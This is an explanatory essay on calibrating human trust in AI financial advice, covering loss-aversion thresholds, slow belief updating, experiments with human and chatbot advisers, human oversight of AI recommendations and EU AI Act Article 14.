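Using the recommendation as a reference point makes people follow the AI even when it recommends a risk, so a researcher is more likely to mistake this effect for trust. Asking customers for their own estimates would help to reveal it. A customer who thinks the fund has a 40% chance of falling, and who would lose twice as much from a fall as they would gain from a rise, has no good financial reason to invest. If that customer invests when the AI recommends the fund, but not when it only gives the same forecast, trust in the AI's accuracy can't explain the difference.

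## Telling justified caution from miscalibrated trust

A bank customer who rejects advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time may distrust it too much, or may find the possible loss too large. To tell these cases apart, we first need to work out how reliable the AI must be for its advice to be worth following.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose that following a good recommendation gains the customer an amount G, and following a bad one costs the customer an amount L. Ignoring the AI leaves the money in savings, with no gain or loss. If p is the chance that the recommendation is good, following it pays on average when:

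p × G > (1 − p) × L

This is the same as:

p > L / (G + L)

If G is $100 and L is $300, the threshold is 300/400, or 75%. An AI that is right 80% of the time is above the threshold, so following its advice gains 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 300 = $20 on average.

For a loss-averse customer, each lost dollar counts λ times, so the threshold becomes:

p > λL / (G + λL)

With a λ of 2, this is 600/700, or about 86%. The same AI now falls short, because its gains are worth 80 to the customer and its losses count as 120. (The formula leaves out probability weighting and the curve of the value function, which matter more when the bad outcome is a rare disaster.)

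The threshold rises sharply with the size of the possible loss. If the customer could lose only $100, the threshold would be 50% with a λ of 1 and 67% with a λ of 2. If the customer could lose $900, it would be 90% and 95%. Someone can therefore follow an AI on small investments and refuse it on large ones without changing their mind about how good it is.

The p in the formula is also the chance that this particular recommendation is good. An AI that is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about large index funds and 60% of the time about start-ups. A customer who refuses its advice about a start-up may know that it is less accurate about start-ups.

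### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

It helps to rewrite the rule using odds. An 80% chance of being right means odds of 4 to 1, and the customer should follow the advice when:

p / (1 − p) > λ × L / G

The largest loss a customer would risk for a $100 gain is therefore $100 times the odds, divided by λ. The table applies this formula to four customers, all advised by an AI that is actually right 80% of the time.

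| Believes the AI is right | λ | Largest loss risked for a $100 gain | Response if the loss is $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | $400 | Follows |
| 67% | 1 | $200 | Refuses |
| 80% | 2 | $200 | Refuses |
| 90% | 2 | $450 | Follows |

The customer who puts the AI's accuracy at 67% trusts it too little, and accurate information about its record should change that customer's mind. The customer with a λ of 2 who puts it at 80% already has calibrated trust, so the same information would change nothing. If the advice is right, a researcher who sorts decisions into the usual four cases will record under-reliance for both customers.

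Following the advice doesn't prove that trust is calibrated either. The customer who believes the figure is 90% expects too much of the AI, but loss aversion hides the mistake. If told the true figure, this customer would refuse the advice.

Varying G and L to see when people stop following the advice can't, on its own, separate distrust from loss aversion. The two customers who refuse would make the same choice at every combination of G and L, since both stop when the loss is more than twice the gain. Varying the stakes measures only the odds divided by λ, and a low result could come from low odds or a high λ.

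Researchers therefore also have to measure beliefs in a way that loss aversion can't distort. They can offer the customer two bets that each pay $10, one if the AI's recommendation turns out to be good and the other with a known chance, such as 70%. They raise the known chance until the customer switches to it. A customer who switches at 80% is treating the AI as right about 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Neither bet can lose money, so λ doesn't affect the choice. Researchers can then combine the two measurements to calculate λ. If the possible gain is $100 and this customer stops following the advice when the possible loss passes $200, λ is 4 × 100/200, or 2.

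Some people dislike any bet with unknown odds, which would make their belief in the AI look lower than it is. Researchers can check for this by also offering $10 if the recommendation turns out to be bad. The two switching points should add up to about 100%, and a much lower total means the customer is avoiding uncertainty. Researchers should also ask these questions before the customer decides, so the answers can't be a justification of the choice.

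Another check is to add $300 to every outcome. Ignoring the AI then leaves the customer with $300 for certain, while following it leaves $400 or nothing. If the customer thinks of all this money as a gain, the threshold is 75% whatever λ is, so the loss-averse customer who believes 80% should now follow the advice and the distrustful customer should still refuse. The check fails if the customer comes to see the $300 as already theirs, because ending up with nothing would then feel like a loss again.

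### Is loss aversion a mistake?

If a customer refuses good advice because of loss aversion, the bank might want to change the customer's mind. Whether the bank should try depends partly on whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference.

The best argument for calling it a bias is that it can cost people a lot over many decisions. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations like the one above, each with an 80% chance of gaining $100 and a 20% chance of losing $300. A customer with a λ of 2 who judges them one at a time refuses them all. A customer who follows them all gains $2,000 on average and has only about a 9% chance of ending up with less money than at the start. Many loss-averse people would happily accept those odds if they saw the whole series at once. (The 9% assumes that the recommendations succeed or fail independently. In a market crash, many would fail together.)

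Loss aversion also changes with details that shouldn't matter. Zeif and Yechiam more than doubled the share of people who accepted the same even gamble, mainly by changing which other gambles people saw and their order. If a bank uses a questionnaire to measure its customers' loss aversion and then acts on the result, it could be responding to an effect of the questionnaire's layout.

If losing $300 really feels twice as bad as winning $300 feels good, it makes sense to give the loss twice the weight. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* cites an earlier experiment in which people rated equal gains and losses as about equally intense, although it describes the wider evidence as mixed. People who refuse a gamble because they overestimate how much a loss will hurt are making a mistake.

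On the other hand, a λ of 2 is a preference, so it can't be false in the way a belief can. A customer who thinks an AI is right 67% of the time when it is right 80% of the time is mistaken about a fact, but no fact shows that a loss of $300 should count exactly three times as much as a gain of $100. The customer also has to live with the result. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* points out that an AI system that simply maximises expected returns will make risky bets that its users find unacceptable.

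The argument from repetition is also weak when a decision is made only once. A customer who follows a single recommendation has a 20% chance of losing $300, with no later gains to offset the loss. Some refusals that look like loss aversion reflect costs that an observer has missed. If losing $300 would also cause $150 in overdraft charges, L is $450 and the threshold is 82%, so even a customer with a λ of 1 should refuse an AI that is right 80% of the time.

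A bank could show the customer the figures for 100 recommendations and then ask again. If the customer then wants to follow the advice, refusing it earlier was a mistake by their own standards. The bank has little left to correct if they still refuse. The case for respecting loss aversion is strongest for a single large decision about one's own money and weaker for a long run of small decisions. It is weaker still for decisions on behalf of others, since a doctor's dislike of losses is a poor reason to deny a patient a better treatment.

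### When the adviser weighs losses differently

An AI adviser can agree with a customer about every probability and still recommend something the customer doesn't want. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* had nine language models choose between guaranteed amounts and gambles with two equally likely outcomes, using imaginary sums of £0.20 to £12. Their estimated loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the traditional human estimate of 2.25.

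Suppose an AI that weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1) advises a customer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) on whether to keep money in savings or invest in a fund that could gain $100 or lose $300. The AI will recommend the fund whenever the chance of success is above 75%, but the customer will want it only above 86%. Between these figures, the customer will reject the AI's advice even if they fully believe its forecast. For a loss-tolerant customer with a λ of 0.5, the threshold is 60%, so between 60% and 75% the AI will recommend savings to somebody who would rather invest. If the AI gave the probability and the amounts as well as its recommendation, customers could apply their own weights.

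A λ near 1 doesn't mean a model always picks the option with the higher average payoff. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid more on average, but Llama 4 Maverick took it only 32% of the time. The models were choosing for themselves, and may behave differently when advising a customer.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's advice. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same risky choices to 20 language models and 360 paid US participants. Models trained for mathematical reasoning usually chose the option with the higher average payoff, whether the choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models were much more sensitive to that framing, and were also more sensitive to it than people were. A customer who asks a conversational model how to avoid losing money could therefore get different advice from someone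 in the same situation who asks how to make money. The study used only three basic pairs of options, selected because people tend not to follow average payoffs in such choices, so the differences may be smaller for other choices.

In practice, an AI adviser may be more cautious than its user. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. Results from small gambles are therefore a poor guide to the portfolio a model will recommend.

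### Beliefs that lag behind the evidence

Measuring beliefs directly shows one way in which trust becomes miscalibrated. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work through 7,200 trials with a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had written in advance. The AI checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about images, and its accuracy differed between the three tasks. Participants revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. (Bayes' rule is the standard formula for combining an existing belief with new evidence.)

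Suppose somebody expects an AI to be right 60% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen it get six out of ten recommendations right. They then see it get 19 of the next 20 right. By Bayes' rule, they should now expect it to be right 25 times out of 30, or 83% of the time. If they raise their estimate by only half as much, they end up at 72%. With $100 to gain and $300 to lose, the threshold for following the AI is 75%, so they will refuse an AI that they should follow.

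The same slowness can cause over-reliance. Someone who believes just as firmly that the AI is right 90% of the time, and then sees it get only 10 out of 20 right, should lower their estimate to 63%. If they adjust only half as far, they end up at 77% and will keep following an AI they should now refuse.

Revising a belief slowly can be correct. If the initial belief of 60% had been as firm as one based on 40 past recommendations, Bayes' rule would have given 72%. The finding that people move half as far as they should therefore depends on how firm the researchers assumed people's initial beliefs were.

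Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Each extra 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, since a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because somebody who knows nothing about an AI's travel planning can reasonably treat good grammar checking as slight evidence that the system is well made. The danger is that people who see an AI check grammar well will also trust it to plan travel when it does that badly. This matters more as people use one chatbot for many different tasks.

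These beliefs were a better predictor of whether participants relied on the AI than their confidence in themselves was. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found a similar link among doctors recruited online, who each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with advice from a simulated AI. The doctors received $2, plus 10 cents for each correct final diagnosis. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

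The bonus was the same for every case, so changes in the stakes can't explain these differences. But doctors who trusted the AI more may also have been less sure of their own diagnoses, so trust may not have caused all of the differences.

### Preferring humans but following the AI

People's stated views of advisers can suggest a miscalibration that doesn't appear in their decisions. According to Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, a 2026 Gallup survey found that 79% of Americans had confidence in financial advisers, while under 30% trusted AI for financial guidance. These figures would lead one to expect customers to ignore an AI's recommendations.

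In November 2026, Kappes and colleagues reported three investment experiments with over 1,250 people that contradict this expectation. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice moved their investments just as much. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes two such experiments in more detail, with 138 and 578 people. In each round, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from a human or an AI, and chose again. One experiment had 32 rounds and the other had 26, and participants' pay depended on the results. Participants in the first experiment averaged 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, with no detectable difference between human and AI advice.

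The average preference was small, but some people had strong preferences and did follow their preferred adviser more. For everyone else, a stated preference seems to have made almost no difference once they saw the advice. This doesn't show that their trust was calibrated, because giving both advisers equal weight is appropriate if they are equally good but a mistake if one is much better.

People may go wrong earlier, when they decide whom to ask. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three experiments with real payments and 1,176 participants, who received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle suggests that people are unsure what an AI can do until they see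 its recommendations. If so, a customer who never opens the bank's AI adviser may be under-relying on it in a way that a study of reactions to advice would miss. (Not everything points the same way. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong "human superiority effect".)

People can also trust an AI more than a person without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

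### Misjudging the loss

Customers can also be right about the AI's accuracy and wrong about L. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, published in August 2026 by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, warns that people who take tips from general-purpose chatbots are not covered if things go wrong. Crowdfund Insider's *Younger UK Consumers Reportedly Trust AI More than Finfluencers and Media* reports that 44% of people in the FCA's survey wrongly believed the FCA regulated AI-generated financial information. Nearly a third thought the usual compensation and complaints schemes would apply, and 38% said they would be comfortable investing on an AI's output alone.

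Suppose a customer wrongly believes that someone will refund half the cost of bad advice. A $300 loss then looks like a $150 loss, and the accuracy they require from the AI before following it falls from 75% to 60%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, they will follow it and lose money on average. A clear statement that nobody will refund the money would help them. Better information about the AI's accuracy wouldn't, because they already know how accurate it is.

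### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Loss aversion can't justify the mistakes in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, because one of the two funds was better whatever the market did. The experiment ran online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played advisers or banks. Participants earned £4.46 on average, including a fixed £2.50. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

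Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to invest each time. They then chose between two providers of the same index fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For somebody investing all 100 units, what remains of each purchase after both charges, before any change in the market, is:

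provider A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

provider B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

The market multiplies both figures by the same amount, so B pays more whether prices rise or fall. For somebody investing only 30 units, A always pays more, with 25.48 against 23.28. B becomes the better provider above about 67 units.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The table shows what happened when an adviser promoted one of them.

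| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Participant who reported working as a financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Investors who expected honest help had good reason to take the ordinary chatbot's advice. Nobody had told them that it was promoting a particular provider, and when Greubel and colleagues simply asked the same model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time.

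The trust that investors placed in the bank's chatbot is harder to defend. They knew that another participant, who represented the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. This made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected it to make investors more sceptical. Investors didn't know which provider would earn the bonus, so they couldn't just do the opposite of what the chatbot recommended, but they could have given its advice less weight and checked the fees more carefully.

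The chatbot chose at random which provider to promote, so its advice was right about half of the time. An investor who can pick the better provider 64% of the time without advice should give such advice no weight. Averaged across the two columns for the bank's chatbot, 63% of investors chose the better provider, almost the same as with no advice, because the advice helped some investors about as much as it harmed others.

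Biased advice also misled the kind of investors who did well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48% did so when the ordinary chatbot promoted the worse one. These investors tended to have higher financial literacy, and Greubel and colleagues question whether literacy alone can protect people from biased AI advice. But many of them may have just picked the lower management fee, which was the right choice for anyone investing that much. Only 28% of those who invested less chose correctly without advice, which fits that explanation. The 88% therefore probably overstates how well investors understood the fees, and this could be why the chatbot influenced so many of them.

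## Human oversight of AI advice

A bank could guard against bad AI advice by having an employee check every recommendation before a customer sees it. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person can check, reject or correct an AI's advice before it takes effect. The overseer has to notice and reject bad advice but leave good advice alone, because rejecting everything would stop every error but make the AI useless to the bank.

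### What caution costs

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The overseer catches 30 of the wrong ones, but also rejects 95 of the 950 good ones. If each wrongful rejection costs the bank $1 and each accepted error costs C, oversight pays when:

30 × C > 95 × $1

This is true when C is more than about $3.20. (If the overseer's time cost another 10 cents per recommendation, C would have to be more than $6.50.)

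Fear of a loss might make the overseer more cautious, so that they catch 35 errors instead of 30 but reject 190 good recommendations instead of 95. The extra caution prevents 5 more errors but adds 95 wrongful rejections, so it saves money only when C is more than $19 (95/5). The table shows the total cost of both kinds of mistake.

| Cost of an accepted error | No overseer | Overseer | More cautious overseer |
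|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $100 | $135 | $220 |
| $10 | $500 | $295 | $340 |
| $30 | $1,500 | $695 | $640 |

When an error costs $10, even the more cautious overseer is much better than none. A bank that only compared its results with and without oversight would see this improvement but miss the $45 it was losing to the extra caution.

Loss aversion could cause this extra caution. An overseer might experience an accepted error as a loss and a wrongful rejection as a missed gain. With a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, an error that costs $10 feels like one that costs $22.50, which is above $19, so the overseer becomes more cautious. With a λ of 1.31, the error feels like $13.10 and the overseer does not become more cautious. If the bank deducted money from the overseer's bonus for both kinds of mistake, in proportion to their cost, both would be losses and λ would cancel out.

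One measure of how well an overseer tells good advice from bad is the share of bad advice they accept plus the share of good advice they reject. A perfect overseer scores 0%. An overseer who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 100%, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. In the example, the overseer scores 40% + 10% = 50%, and the more cautious overseer scores 30% + 20% = 50%. Fear of a loss has changed how much advice the overseer accepts without making them better at spotting errors.

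Oversight also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the overseer still catches 60% of the errors and rejects 10% of the good advice. The overseer then catches 6 errors but rejects 99 good recommendations, so oversight pays only if an error costs more than $16.50.

The overseer may also catch a smaller share of the errors. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that people have more reason to follow an AI without thinking when it is usually right. A company that wants the best combined performance from its AI and staff may therefore have to weigh the AI's quality against the staff's attention.

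### A banker with the final say

The savings-bank experiment by Hinz and colleagues tested how an overseer changes the advice and how customers respond to the overseer. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans, which can pay well but lose money if the borrower defaults. The researchers trained a neural network on over a million past loans, and it predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time.

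In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating and then made a final recommendation. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two that the researchers picked at random. Their final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time, so they weren't just approving whatever it produced.

The bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better. Giving bankers the final say therefore didn't detectably raise or lower the accuracy of the advice.

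Between 4 October and 26 November 2021, the researchers recruited 137 customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer received €10 and, for each of ten loans, €100 to invest or keep. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual outcome of one decision. Customers decided once alone and again after seeing advice from the AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from the banker and AI together but presented as the banker's alone.

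For the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when the AI advised alone. Across all ten loans, a banker's involvement raised the match rate by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

The increase was 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the others. Only the 21-point increase was clearly greater than zero, but the difference between the two increases could still be due to chance (p is about 0.17, assuming independence). A later online experiment found the same pattern, which makes it more believable that human involvement matters most for risky investments.

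The banker seems to have made the advice more acceptable without making it better. For the ten loans that customers saw, the AI alone made seven correct recommendations, as did the bankers and AI together. Customers followed the advice about as often when they didn't know that the banker had used an AI, so they don't seem to have valued the combination of the two.

In an online experiment in July and August 2024, Hinz and colleagues gave all participants identical advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. They analysed the decisions of 87 German speakers, who received £2 and could earn a bonus from one randomly chosen investment. Participants' decisions matched the advice 71% of the time when it came from a banker using AI and 65% of the time when it came from AI alone (p = 0.08). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the gap was 7 percentage points and statistically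 significant. Great faith in bankers' accuracy can't explain the result, because before participants learned who would advise them, they expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time.

Loss aversion doesn't explain the effect either, because customers could lose the same amount whoever advised them. Hinz and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on the adviser, especially among people who are unsure what to do. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because participants rated their trust only after receiving the advice.

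Hinz and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement increased customers' payoffs by 45%. They analysed the logarithm of each payoff, which gives enormous weight to total losses, so the figure doesn't mean that customers had 45% more money. For example, a customer who keeps €100 in all ten decisions has 11% more money than one who keeps €100 in nine and loses everything in the tenth, but the researchers' method would put the difference at 59%.

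Customers benefited because most of the advice was good. If a banker's presence makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, 15.5 percentage points more often, their share of correct decisions rises by about 6 points when 70% of the advice is right and falls by about 6 points when only 30% is. A bank that adds a human without checking whether that person can spot errors may therefore only make its customers less careful.

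### When people overrule good advice

The savings bank's advisers at least did no detectable harm, but people with the final say in other workplaces have wasted much of the benefit of AI.

In *Augment or Automate?*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested GPT-4 in the recruitment of teachers in Ghana. According to the trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), evaluators at the non-profit Lead for Ghana scored applicants' answers to six questions in July and August 2023. Applicants with a high enough average score went on to an interview. For some applications, the evaluators then saw GPT-4's scores, with or without its reasons, and could revise their own. For others, GPT-4 made the selection alone. The registration mentions no bonus for accurate scoring.

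Letting GPT-4 select the applicants raised hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with human evaluators alone, which implies an increase from about 15% to 26%. Giving the evaluators GPT-4's scores didn't improve the results, because they consistently disregarded the scores. They didn't believe GPT-4 could recognise the signs of a good teacher.

The organisation didn't know which applications had gone to which group, so its later decisions shouldn't have favoured the AI's choices. But an applicant who is hired won't necessarily teach well. The organisation normally has only 10 to 15 evaluators, so the failure of AI assistance may reflect the habits of a few people. In VoxDev's *What role can (should) economists play in shaping the future of AI?* (2025), Yanagizawa-Drott, one of the researchers, describes the evaluators as often overburdened. People with more time might have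 used the scores better.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined 15 companies that had introduced job tests for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers on average. The managers may have known things about applicants that the test didn't measure, but on balance they seem to have overruled it because of bias or mistakes.

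People may also overrule an algorithm because their goals differ from their employer's. Irlenbusch describes research by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which managers pursued other objectives by overriding recommendations, and so lost some of the benefit of better predictions. Training such managers to recognise AI errors wouldn't help much, because they aren't trying to make the most accurate decision.

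Discretion can also be valuable. Irlenbusch cites Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that people improved loan evaluations when they corrected an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to check them against. A banker who knows that a borrower has just lost a job should overrule an AI recommendation made without that information. The evaluators in Ghana had no extra information of this kind, since they and GPT-4 were scoring the same written answers.

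### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk uses include credit scoring that could deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications. Investment advice isn't a listed use, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the bank customer's AI adviser.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

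- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control.

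Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July. The new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, apply from 2 August 2028.

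Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject advice, but it doesn't set a standard for how well they use it. The overseer who rejects 190 good recommendations and the one who rejects 95 could both comply. The article also mentions the danger of relying on AI too much but not the danger of relying on it too little, which was the problem in Ghana. Warning those evaluators about automation bias might have given them another reason to disregard GPT-4.

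The uncertain effects of general warnings about AI errors suggest that awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard against over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still accept bad advice if they have 200 cases to check in a morning, or if their employer blames them only for overruling the AI.

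### Do the proposed remedies improve judgement?

Threatening overseers with a loss seems mainly to change how much they rely on AI. Bockstedt and Buckman found that it removed a preference for human help, but their participants were delegating tasks, so the study doesn't show whether they could recognise bad advice. In Haduong and Smith's first fake-review experiment, the larger threat made people slightly more likely to accept good advice but no better at resisting bad advice. A penalty might still help an overseer who can spot errors but isn't trying, but it can't give someone knowledge they lack. A penalty only for accepting bad advice also encourages excessive caution.

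Stating the AI's overall error rate also mostly affects how much advice people accept, because it doesn't show which recommendations to check. Separate error rates for different kinds of advice would be more useful. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 recommendations concern index funds and are right 98% of the time, while the other 100 concern start-ups and are right 68% of the time. An overseer who rejected all the start-up recommendations would catch 32 of the 50 errors and lose 68 good recommendations, whereas the original overseer caught 30 and lost 95. The share of errors missed plus the share of good recommendations rejected would fall from 50% to 43%. Separate error rates can therefore improve discrimination, at least if the AI's accuracy varies in a way the bank can measure.

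Feedback on performance makes people more willing to use an algorithm that outperforms them. Irlenbusch describes forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues (2021) in which feedback reduced algorithm aversion, and research by Dargnies and colleagues (2026) in which managers delegated more hiring decisions to an algorithm after learning about their own errors. These findings show improvements in overall reliance, but they don't show that people became better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes.

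Ordinary feedback can even make an overseer worse. In the original example, the bank would eventually discover the 20 errors the overseer accepted, because customers would lose money, but it might never discover the 95 good recommendations the overseer rejected, because nobody invested in them. An overseer who hears only about accepted errors will become more cautious. To correct this, the bank could track what would have happened to the rejected investments. That is easy for a fund with a published price, but much harder for a loan the bank never made. Luck also complicates feedback. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle (2023) in which investors struggled to distinguish skill from luck, and so were slow to move to better-performing algorithms.

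Having overseers decide before they see the AI's advice should give them an independent opinion to compare with it. This may well reduce over-reliance, but there is no good evidence here that it helps them tell good advice from bad. The evaluators in Ghana scored each application first and then disregarded GPT-4's scores. The dermatologists tested in 2023 also diagnosed each image first. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 14% of its bad advice and rejected 90% of its good advice. These error rates add up to 104%, slightly worse than the 100% expected from accepting advice at random. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may not have caused these results.

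Adjusting the advice to the user's trust has had the most encouraging results. In a series of experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had participants rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each question. The next advice came with reasons to believe it if trust was below 5, and with reasons to doubt it if trust was above 8. In one experiment, a real language model, Llama 3.1, helped people answer school science questions. Each group had 30 participants, who earned $1 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

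| When trust was low or high | Ordinary advice | Adjusted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected good advice (low trust) | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted bad advice (high trust) | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error shares (low and high trust together) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answer correct (low and high trust together) | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The sum fell by about 15 points, so participants became better at telling good advice from bad instead of simply accepting more or less of it. Explaining every piece of advice helped less in the researchers' other experiments, and explanations that always supported the AI made doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

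The reasons to doubt the advice may have worked partly because they were a sign that the AI was less certain. Llama generated ten answers to each question, and the system could offer a counter-argument only if at least one of the ten disagreed with the rest. But in another experiment, a compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, even though it added no information. This suggests that some people could have spotted the errors if they had stopped to think.

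The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the adjusted advice could affect people's trust and therefore which of their later decisions counted as "low trust" or "high trust". But in two of the earlier experiments, combining both adjustments also gave the best results when the researchers counted all decisions, regardless of trust. One of those experiments tested doctors, with 20 in each group.

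This remedy would be difficult to use in a bank or hospital. Participants learned the right answer after every question and kept reporting their trust, which few overseers do. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings.

High trust may also be justified. The simulated AI in most of these experiments was right 64% or 71% of the time, whereas the AI in the overseer example is right 95% of the time. An overseer who rates their trust in that AI at 9 out of 10 isn't making a mistake. Repeatedly giving the overseer plausible reasons to doubt it could do more harm, through wrongful rejections, than good, through prevented errors.
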